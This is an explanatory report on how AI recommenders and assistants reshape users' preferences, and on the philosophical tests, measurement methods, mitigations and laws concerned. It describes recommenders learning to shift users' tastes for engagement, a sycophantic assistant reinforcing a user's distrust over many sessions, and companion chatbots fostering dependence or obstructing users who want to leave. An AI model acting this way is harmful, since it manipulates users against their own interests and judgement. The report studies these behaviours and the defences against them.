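| ParetoUD | Every reachable self's, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

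Diana's example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Both object to the influence at first and, once influenced, always want it. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana at least sometimes and the other system to leave Bob alone. A general rule that uses only the ratings and what each action leads to must treat the two cases alike. If we are right to treat them differently, the reason must be something the ratings don't capture.

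### Changing selves

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone trained a recommender. Derek's example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two years earlier, Parfit had argued that nobody can judge a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at a particular moment. He examined the present-aim theory, under which people should pursue what they want now and give no special weight to what they will want later. Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to the initial-preference standard. Parfit also examined the self-interest theory, under which people should do what is best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with their present desires. Applying that theory requires a further account of what "best" means for someone whose values will change.

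Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise, which is to take a weighted average of what the different selves value. If worried Alice gets weight w and relaxed Alice gets the rest, refusing beats soothing when

50w − 20(1 − w) > −50w + 80(1 − w), which means w > 1/2

With equal weights, the two plans tie. If relaxed Alice expressed the same feelings on a scale twice as wide, worried Alice would need more than two thirds of the weight to win. Somebody therefore has to set a common scale as well as the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that reassessing the weights at each decision could produce inconsistent plans. For example, an assistant might refuse to order a burger on Monday but order one on Friday because Alice's weights had shifted.

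L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether a person's earlier self can judge a change in preferences. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. People choosing whether to have a child can't reliably imagine how they will value the result, and Paul argues that ordinary rational choice gives them no basis for deciding. This weakens the case for judging a change by the preferences someone had before it, but doesn't show that the later preferences are trustworthy.

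In 2019 L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew replied that a nudge that manipulates people into new preferences could pass this test, and suggested that people should have to approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his idea to an AI system's whole sequence of actions. This stricter test protects Alice from being soothed, but it also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana when she is tired.

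### How a preference came about

Perhaps the history of a preference matters more than the date of the judgement. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are unripe. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, uses the fox to criticise the idea that society should simply satisfy people's wants. On that view, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster uses the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that someone has adjusted to the available options in this way. If Ruth loses interest in her town council after her feed stops showing her the local paper, her satisfaction with the feed is weak evidence that it serves her well.

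Elster doesn't object to people knowingly adjusting their wishes to what is possible, which he calls character planning. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that Elster never properly explains how this differs from forming adaptive preferences. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences involve *covert influence*, meaning that they have an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it because they were out of reach. Unconscious formation alone doesn't set adaptive preferences apart, since hunger also makes people want things without any conscious decision.

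This suggests testing Ruth's case by telling her what the feed did. If her boredom with the council disappears, it probably depended on her not knowing. If she is still bored, the feed's influence was hidden but did not need to be hidden to work. In the bookshop experiment, the preferences of most readers who had kept their book survived a similar test, so the influence on many of them may not have been covert in Colburn's strict sense.

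In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman asks a related question about how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her acceptance must also not come from something that impairs her ability to reflect. Worried Alice would presumably have resisted an assistant that set out to soothe her, so her new attitude doesn't count as her own. A slower process is harder to judge. If the assistant soothes her a little each week, by week six she may not object to the next step, even though in week one she would have objected to the whole process.

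The history can also be hard to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that two groups of people who made moral judgements over several sessions came to rely on fewer features of the cases. Their answers alone don't show why. They may have stopped weighing all the information, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the later answers are better.

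### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues propose to separate permissible change from manipulation by asking what people want their preferences to be and how they want them to change. Learning and deliberate character planning pass this test, while induced addiction and subliminal influence fail. The test can also distinguish Diana, who may well wish she were someone who exercised, from Bob, who, before the system converts him, has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its ratings apply to what happens and not to changes in preferences.

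Ashton and Franklin give an example of a welcome change. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that protected his current tastes from all influence would leave him with one he wants to lose. They suggest that a system could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell people what it thinks they like and let them correct it. Paul's argument implies that such consent has limits, because a person may not understand what she is agreeing to become.

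Meta-preferences also help with the simpler version of Alice's case. If she asks for a burger on a Friday night but still wants to be someone who eats well, the assistant has a reason to remind her of her instruction. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Passing a fast-food restaurant changes what people want for dinner without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change that wish too.

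However, they admit that a recommender could aim to change the meta-preferences first and then change everything else with the user's approval. Nobody knows how easy this would be. Something like this happens in the second version of Alice's story, where the assistant removes the worry that made her want to resist fast food. The economist David George argued in 2001 that we can still judge someone's welfare after her higher-level preferences change, unless they change in tandem with her lower-level ones, as Alice's do.

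People's meta-preferences can also be bad guides when no AI is involved. Colburn describes Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have disobedient feelings. Friedman thinks the woman may be more autonomous if she follows the disobedient feeling and revises the wish. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but this woman's wish to be obedient is strong too.

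Kanwal and Tran avoid relying on any single test. They propose five limits on a system:

- It should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values.
- She should endorse the result at the end.
- It should not change her too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- It should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

They call these limits meta-preferences, although designers would set them and the user might not share them. Relaxed Alice would pass the endorsement test. The limits on the size and speed of change might still catch the assistant, but only if someone had decided how much was too much.

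### Helping people without a complete theory

People have always helped friends and relatives whose wishes change, often acceptably, without having solved these problems. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason for cautious optimism about AI assistants. They compare the problem to voting. Countries hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would want.

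Suppose Alice had asked a friend to stop her from ordering fast food. The friend would probably object the first time she wavered and ask what had changed. If Alice said that her test results were fine, or still wanted the burger a week later, the friend would give in. Neither the Alice who asked for help nor the Alice who wants the burger would consider this the best policy, but both could accept it. The friend also uses information that the eight objectives leave out, such as Alice's reasons and whether her change of mind is lasting.

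That reply shows that some help can be acceptable, but not which kinds. People disagree about nudges and about how far to interfere with a friend's bad habits, and a company would have to pick one answer, or a rule for choosing among several, for millions of users. A friend also earns nothing from Alice's orders and has limited power over what she thinks. If the friend oversteps, Alice can get angry, and other people can tell her she is right to. An assistant that has soothed her for two years may get no complaints from her, so her approval doesn't show that it has behaved like a good friend.

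## How can preference shaping be measured and limited?

To tell whether a feed has changed what Ruth wants, we need to know what she liked before, what she would like now without the feed, and whether the difference lasts. We can't learn any of this from her clicks today.

### What a measurement needs

Suppose researchers randomly give some people a new feed and leave the rest on the old one. Everyone rates their interest in national politics from 0 to 100. After eight weeks, the first group goes back to the old feed. These figures are invented:

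| Group | Before | After eight weeks | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feed | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Old feed throughout | 40 | 47 | 45 |

Interest rose by 12 points with the new feed, but also by 7 points without it, perhaps because of an election. The new feed's own effect is the difference:

(52 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 5 points

Two months later the gap is 2 points, so most of the effect was temporary. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have reported an effect of 12 points, and without the follow-up they would have reported 5.

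Repeated surveys also show how much preferences change when nobody is trying to change them. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data from people who rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and forecast their own later ratings. They also reported life events and explained why some forecasts were wrong, which helps to separate the effect of a new job, for example, from that of an app. *HorizonBench* measures change as the absolute difference between consecutive ratings, so random variation adds up instead of cancelling out, and someone who alternates between 5 and 6 seems to change every time. A threshold determines which differences count.

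Some preferences also need longer follow-up than others. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the experiment on X's feed suggests that political identities shift more slowly than opinions on current issues. If so, finding no change in party loyalty after seven weeks is weak evidence that it would stay the same over several years.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows that a short test can miss lasting effects. To encourage people to go to bed, a video platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, people eligible for the reminders used the app 14.75% more late at night during the campaign week, and 2.18% more overall. Their usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

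Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The campaign produced new data on how these users responded, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. If so, the lasting change was in the recommender, and the users had liked celebrities all along. But some of them may also have formed a habit of staying up. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give both groups the same feed after the campaign, or ask them about their preferences outside the app.

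### Why checking single outputs misses a pattern

A reviewer who watched one of those videos would have seen a celebrity giving sensible advice. Safety tests that score a chat assistant's answers one at a time have the same weakness. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming them, until the user finds it harder to consider others. The paper has no data on how often this happens.

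Time between messages matters as well. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The first may be curious about the subject, while the second may be in growing trouble. A system that measures only the amount of text could treat them alike.

Li and colleagues suggest testing whole histories, while varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and the assistant's memory settings. A tester could check whether the assistant becomes surer of an unproven theory, or brings up a weakness that the user mentioned in another context. Such tests measure the assistant's behaviour. Finding out what happens to people requires other evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues compare three sources of it:

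- **Randomised trials** can show what caused a change, but people drop out, behave differently when they know someone is recording them, and rarely take part for longer than a few weeks.
- **Field studies** capture ordinary use on a large scale. They can't easily separate the assistant's effect from everything else in a person's life, and companies hold most of the data.
- **Simulated users** let researchers test dangerous behaviour without hurting anyone. Over long periods the simulations become unrealistic, and they can't reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the model's training data.

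A four-week trial by Fang and others, which Li and colleagues discuss, shows how hard it is to establish causes. The type of chatbot and conversation people received made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but that may be because lonely people used it more.

Detecting a pattern that develops over months requires keeping months of private conversations. A company could use the same records to influence people more effectively. Li and colleagues therefore want monitoring systems to collect as little data as possible, with users' consent, and to delete it after a limited time.

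### Estimating the effect before release

A trial can measure a recommender's effects only by exposing people to them. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed a four-step method for estimating these effects beforehand, using records that a platform already has.

1. **Learn how users change.** A neural network reads which items each person saw and chose, and predicts her preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the researchers assume a formula that connects them to choices. They train the network to predict preferences that would make the recorded choices likely.
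2. **Simulate the proposed recommender.** Starting from a user's real history, the new recommender picks a list and the network predicts what she would choose from it. That choice joins her history, and the process repeats. Many runs give a range of possible futures.
3. **Compare the result with trusted references.** One reference is the set of preferences the user started with. The other is how her preferences would develop if a recommender showed her random items, which the paper calls *natural preference shifts*.
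4. **Penalise the gap.** The recommender trains again, and now loses reward for moving users away from the references.

The assumed formula for choices is roughly

P(x) ∝ e^(β · u · x)

Here u stands for the person's preferences, x for an item's features, and u · x for how much she values the item. A higher β means that she picks her favourites more consistently. The gap between two sets of preferences is

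gap = Σ_t [value of the chosen item to her as she is − value of the same item under the reference]

Suppose a feed has led a user, Ruth, to value a scandal story at 8, when she would have valued it at 3 under the reference recommendations. Choosing that story adds 5 to the gap between her actual and reference preferences. The recommender's training reward sums three values for each chosen item: its value to the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would be after random recommendations.

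Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more consistently, which made those preferences more valuable to the recommender. The table shows the total value of the items users chose over ten steps, with recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
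|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things they would have seen no value in at the start. With the penalty, they made choices they would have liked from the start, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this decrease as slight, though it is about 30%.

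A system trained to raise these scores should do well on them, so it is more informative that the method still worked when the recommender trained only on the *learned* model of users. When the researchers evaluated the results with the true simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 5.61 by initial preferences and the unpenalised one scored −1.24.

But the learned model overestimated the worst recommender, the long-term version without a penalty, giving it a total of 8.91 across the three measures when the true total was 6.33. The model still ranked it below the penalised version, so the estimates would help a company choose between the two. A company that instead released any recommender scoring above 8 would have wrongly released the unpenalised one, and on a real platform the company could not check the true total.

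The formula for choices could also be wrong. In one test, the researchers gave the network a somewhat mistaken formula, and it still predicted preferences nearly as well as a method that knew exactly how users changed. A worse formula also predicted choices less accurately, which gives designers some warning, but accurate predictions of choices don't prove that the predicted preferences are right.

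The choice of reference matters just as much. If the reference is Ruth's initial preferences, the penalty would discourage a music app from introducing her to jazz. Using a random feed as the reference assumes that random recommendations are good for her. Carroll and colleagues say that a large gap is a reason to investigate a recommender but doesn't prove it is harmful.

### Taking away the reward for changing people

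An alternative to penalizing a system for changing people is to train it so that changing them doesn't increase its reward. Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which rotates several learners through separate copies of the same environment. On a platform, the copies might be separate groups of users. If a learner gives up a click to make Ruth's group more predictable, it moves to another group before it can benefit, and the next learner gets the extra clicks.

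Context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour in the two unit tests almost to the level seen with ordinary training. The exception was a population of only ten learners with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran that simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further than without it. Users in this simulation come to like whatever they see, so a recommender that correctly identifies a user's favourite topic and keeps showing it will narrow that user's interests, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

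Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first label part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to score. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then use a *path-specific objective*, which rewards an action for all its effects except those it produces by changing the delicate part.

One simple example of a path-specific objective is a robot fetching an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A robot trained with the path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

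For a recommender, the score of an action a is

score(a) = expected clicks after a, if preferences develop as they would have after a default action

Suppose a scandal story would bring an expected 0.2 clicks from Ruth tonight and another 0.5 over the next month by increasing her taste for scandals. A council story would bring 0.4 tonight and leave her tastes unchanged. An ordinary long-term recommender picks the scandal story because its total is 0.7 clicks. A path-specific recommender leaves out the 0.5 clicks that come from changing Ruth's taste, so it picks the council story.

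Someone has to estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues tried simulating a random recommender, assuming a simple rule for how tastes drift, and holding the user's initial preferences fixed. All three methods reduced drift in the news simulation with little loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. The researchers deliberately still allowed the recommenders to gain by making users more loyal to the service.

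Some drift remained, and even a recommender that picked at random caused a little. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. If the stories that interest Ruth most tonight also radicalise her, a path-specific recommender will still show them. The ice cream robot has a related weakness, because if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. A feed that had accidentally narrowed Ruth's interests would likewise serve the narrower interests.

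The method also needs a model of users, because experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects beyond a single step. A company would have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions about how people change.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move someone, whether or not it has an incentive to do so. Their rule compares a proposed system π with a baseline π₀:

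gap_t = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

Σ_t gap_t ≤ B, and gap_t ≤ δ for every t

θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over possible futures, and d is a measure of distance. B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap at each step.

Suppose Ruth's interest in national politics would stay at 40 out of 100 under the baseline. A company considers three feeds, with a budget of 25 and a cap of 8. The figures are invented and show how far each feed moves her interest from the baseline.

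| Feed | Gap in weeks 1 to 6 | Total | Largest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 21 | 6 | Passes |
| Early spike | 12, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 22 | 12 | Fails the cap |
| Small steady shift | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 24 | 4 | Passes |

The feed that fails is the only one whose effect has disappeared by week six. The slow drift passes, although its effect is the largest at that point and still growing. In week seven, both feeds that passed would go over budget, with totals of 28. The small steady shift would go over even though it has not moved Ruth any further since the first week, because the sum counts the same shift again every week.

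Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far someone is from the baseline at any moment. To limit speed, it would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's. The formula also compares averages, so a feed equally likely to push Ruth ten points up or down would have a gap of zero and could polarise people without using any of its budget. Measuring the distance in each simulated future before averaging would fix this.

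The paper leaves B, δ, the baseline and the measure of distance open, and says that they involve moral commitments as well as facts. A company could set them, since it has the data, but it may earn more with a larger budget. A regulator wouldn't earn more from a larger budget but would need a common scale, and it isn't obvious how ten points of interest in politics compare with ten points of interest in expensive phones. Ruth could set her own limits and allow more influence on her fitness than on her vote, but she would probably need help to understand the numbers, and a system might influence the limits she chose. It seems best to let her choose the subjects and have someone independent of the company check the measurements. Separate budgets would still not limit the combined effect if her feed, search engine and assistant all pushed her the same way.

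### Measures that users meet

All these methods depend on the company that trains the system. Other measures give users more control or make them more careful.

The simplest ranking control is a chronological feed. Switching to one had no detectable effect on political attitudes in the experiments on X and at Meta. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that followed accounts carry on the algorithm's influence, anyone who wants to undo it may also have to review those accounts. IDDP also reports a drop in time spent, which suggests that many people found the chronological feed less useful or enjoyable. Neither experiment let people set their own ranking rules. Such rules could reflect what Ruth says she wants, such as more council news, but she would have to write and update them.

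**Judging first.** An assistant could ask Ruth which phone she prefers before it gives advice. The evidence that this helps is modest, because people who answer first may resist good advice as well as bad, and many in the investment experiment changed their first ranking anyway. Recording her first answer would also let Ruth see later that she wanted a repairable phone before the conversation, and ask what changed her mind.

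**Delays.** A shop could make Ruth wait before an agent's order goes through. If about a fifth of a persuasive conversation's effect fades in a week, as the evidence on political conversations suggests, a week's wait would leave four fifths of it. Very little would fade overnight, so a delay that short would have to help by giving her time to find new facts or ask a friend. Even new facts may not change much, since most of the bookshop readers who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored. Waiting is also hard on someone with a broken phone. Friction can also backfire, as it did when the sleep reminders kept people awake.

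**Labels** have had mixed results. In the bookshop, they helped readers spot the bias but didn't clearly change what readers chose. In the search experiments, they weakened the effect of a biased ranking, but only alternating the results between the candidates removed it. A search engine that did this for every question would have to move some of its most useful results down the page.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the best result for a brief warning. Before a political conversation with an AI, some people read a short text explaining that developers can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about two points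 on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

In earlier experiments, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. Warnings may have reduced the AI's effect in Orchinik and Rand's study because it openly argued with people, usually against a view they already held. A warning gave them a reason to discount its arguments and keep their own view. People using a writing assistant may feel that its ideas are their own, and people scrolling through a feed see no argument to discount.

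The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, so that side effect seems small. But every AI in the study had instructions to persuade, and the same warning might also make people resist an assistant that was correcting a false belief. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to test this. They measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so it is unknown whether one warning would still protect someone a month later, or whether people would stop reading it if it appeared every time.

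## Which laws and company rules cover preference shaping?

The main EU, US and Chinese rules ban particular techniques or designs, often only where these lead to a bad decision or serious harm. None of them makes it illegal simply to change what someone wants. If all Ruth has lost through her feed is her interest in the town council, most of the rules don't apply.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

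Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on preference shaping. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A system breaks this rule if it uses a forbidden technique that materially distorts someone's behaviour and thereby causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains each element and advises interpreting the bans narrowly because the fines are high. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited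 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission gives misdirection as one example of a subliminal technique, where a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. That could describe a feed that buries the local paper. Another example is "temporal manipulation", but this means altering someone's sense of time, so it doesn't obviously cover picking the hour when Ruth is most likely to tap.

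The Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly enough to include manipulative techniques that a system learns from its training data or from human feedback, whatever its provider intended. This would cover a chatbot that learned from thumbs-up ratings to encourage vulnerable users. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider can avoid the ban by having taken suitable precautions. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm, but both the guidelines and the European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official preamble, state that no such intention is required.

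Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but they can consider one particular person if the system tailored its influence to that person. They can act before the distortion happens if it is likely. The Commission also borrows from consumer law the principle that accurate information can mislead, which is relevant to systems that filter information.

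The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Article 5(1)(b) has the same harm requirement as Article 5(1)(a) but doesn't require a special technique. It bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An AI game that hooks children with unpredictable rewards could violate it. So could advertising aimed at teenagers who feel worthless, if the vulnerability comes from their age and the harm is serious. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover loneliness or a bad night's sleep in an otherwise secure adult, though exploiting either might still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

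### Can gradual change qualify?

Gradual harm can count as significant under the EU AI Act. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the European Commission's guidelines add that psychological harm may build up before anyone notices it. Cumulative effects, duration and reversibility help determine whether harm is significant, and short-lived effects count for less unless they happen often. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent on it, which may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

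The EU AI Act covers gradual preference change only indirectly. In 2023 *Strengthening the EU AI Act* urged lawmakers to protect "preferences" as well as "behaviour", since each affects the other, but the final Article 5 mentions only behaviour. The guidelines partly make up for this by including the formation of opinions and beliefs in their account of impaired decisions. However, Article 5 still applies only if someone makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made and that decision is likely to harm her or someone else.

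This would be difficult to establish for Ruth's feed. She made hundreds of trivial choices, and losing interest in local politics isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury. If years of late-night scrolling damaged her health, the harm could qualify, but an authority would still have to link it to a forbidden technique and not just to an absorbing app.

The threshold is also poorly suited to small effects on many people. The Commission considers the number of people affected relevant, but it also writes that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A system that very slightly shifted the preferences of ten million voters might therefore escape the ban, even if the combined effect could decide an election.

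### Feeds, interfaces and shops in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires less proof of harm. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't apply to practices that EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

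Courts and regulators have begun to apply these rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a non-profiled feed and to stop switching them back to the profiled one. Meta appealed. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts it had verified. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to deal properly with the risks of autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and its personalised feed.

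Ruth can therefore turn off profiling on a very large platform, but she can't demand more council news.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and it still has to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the Act is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028.

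Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) goes through the draft article by article. Adults could switch off autoplay, notifications unconnected to their own activity, rewards for frequent use, and features that simulate a relationship. Minors wouldn't get these features at all. A free trial could become a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed, and cancelling could be no harder than signing up. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. However, adults would have to find the settings and switch these features off themselves, and research on defaults suggests that many won't.

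The draft also has rules for agents that buy things. Ruth would choose whether to confirm every order, only some, or none. Even if she chose none, the agent's provider would have to tell her and get her confirmation if it had been paid to propose a phone or had another conflict of interest with the seller, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). She wouldn't have to prove that the payment changed the recommendation.

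### The United States

American law is strongest in regulating how companies sign people up for subscriptions and keep them subscribed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies selling automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

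The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down the FTC's broader "click-to-cancel" rule because the agency had skipped a required step, but the older law the FTC used against Amazon still applies.

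These rules deal with payments. If choosing a "main source" costs Ruth no money, it is hard to see what law would stop her news app from asking her to pick one before she has read anything.

Feeds have some constitutional protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression, at least where the platform applies its own content standards. The Court left open whether this protects an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, the kind most likely to drift without anyone intending it.

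Some states regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires them to tell users that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure where people might otherwise be misled. It also requires the chatbot to suggest a break at least every three hours if the company knows the user is a minor. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. The three-hour reminders don't prevent a chatbot from making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye after fifteen minutes.

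### China

China regulates both recommenders and companions. Since March 2022 it has required companies that use recommendation algorithms to let people switch off personalisation and to explain the basic logic of their recommendations. Companies also may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The requirement to offer an off switch applies to platforms of any size, unlike the EU's.

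The newer rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out what providers may not do:

- cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships;
- use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' interests;
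- design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction;
- obstruct someone who asks to leave by continuing the interaction.

The first of these resembles a ban on sycophancy, and the last seems to cover the "one more thing" reply that kept people chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users how long they have been chatting. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that three major Chinese AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced the suspension of their AI agent features.

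However, the rules exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. A general assistant that someone gradually starts to confide in may be hard to classify. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small by EU standards, though authorities can order a company to stop providing the service.

### What AI companies promise

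Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against users' basic interests. The Model Spec is unusually explicit about filtering. OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, and it counts selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as steering.

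The constitution is more explicit about engagement. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to the person's life, and should encourage reliance only where the person would endorse it on reflection. This condition is close to a test of whether people would endorse their own preferences on reflection. OpenAI's document discourages emotional dependence and says models should support users' relationships with other people.

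Both documents set aims for a model but don't guarantee what it will do. They also contain little about the systems around the model, such as one that decides when to send a notification. In the bookshop experiment, leading chatbots promoted sponsored books when instructed to.

The companies differ most on advertising. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertisements out of Claude and not to let advertisers influence its answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT that month for some American users. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not give advertisers people's conversations. But it uses the topic of a conversation to choose advertisements, and can also use past chats unless the user turns personalisation off. Meta announced that from December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI to personalise both advertisements and feeds in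 most countries, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea. It said it would exclude subjects such as health, religion and politics.

Under OpenAI's policy, Ruth's remark about blurred photographs could trigger an advertisement for a camera phone, but it shouldn't make ChatGPT argue for one. This distinction matters because persuasion influenced the bookshop's customers far more than placement did. Breaking such a promise could count as deception under American consumer law, so a voluntary policy can have some legal force.

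### Four cases

| Case | Covered now | Depends on proof | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context:** an assistant mentions Ruth's son to sell her a camera phone | Hiding that the seller paid for the advice (EU, US) | AI Act, if the tailoring impairs her decision and significant harm is likely | Unpaid, accurate advice that uses her remark |
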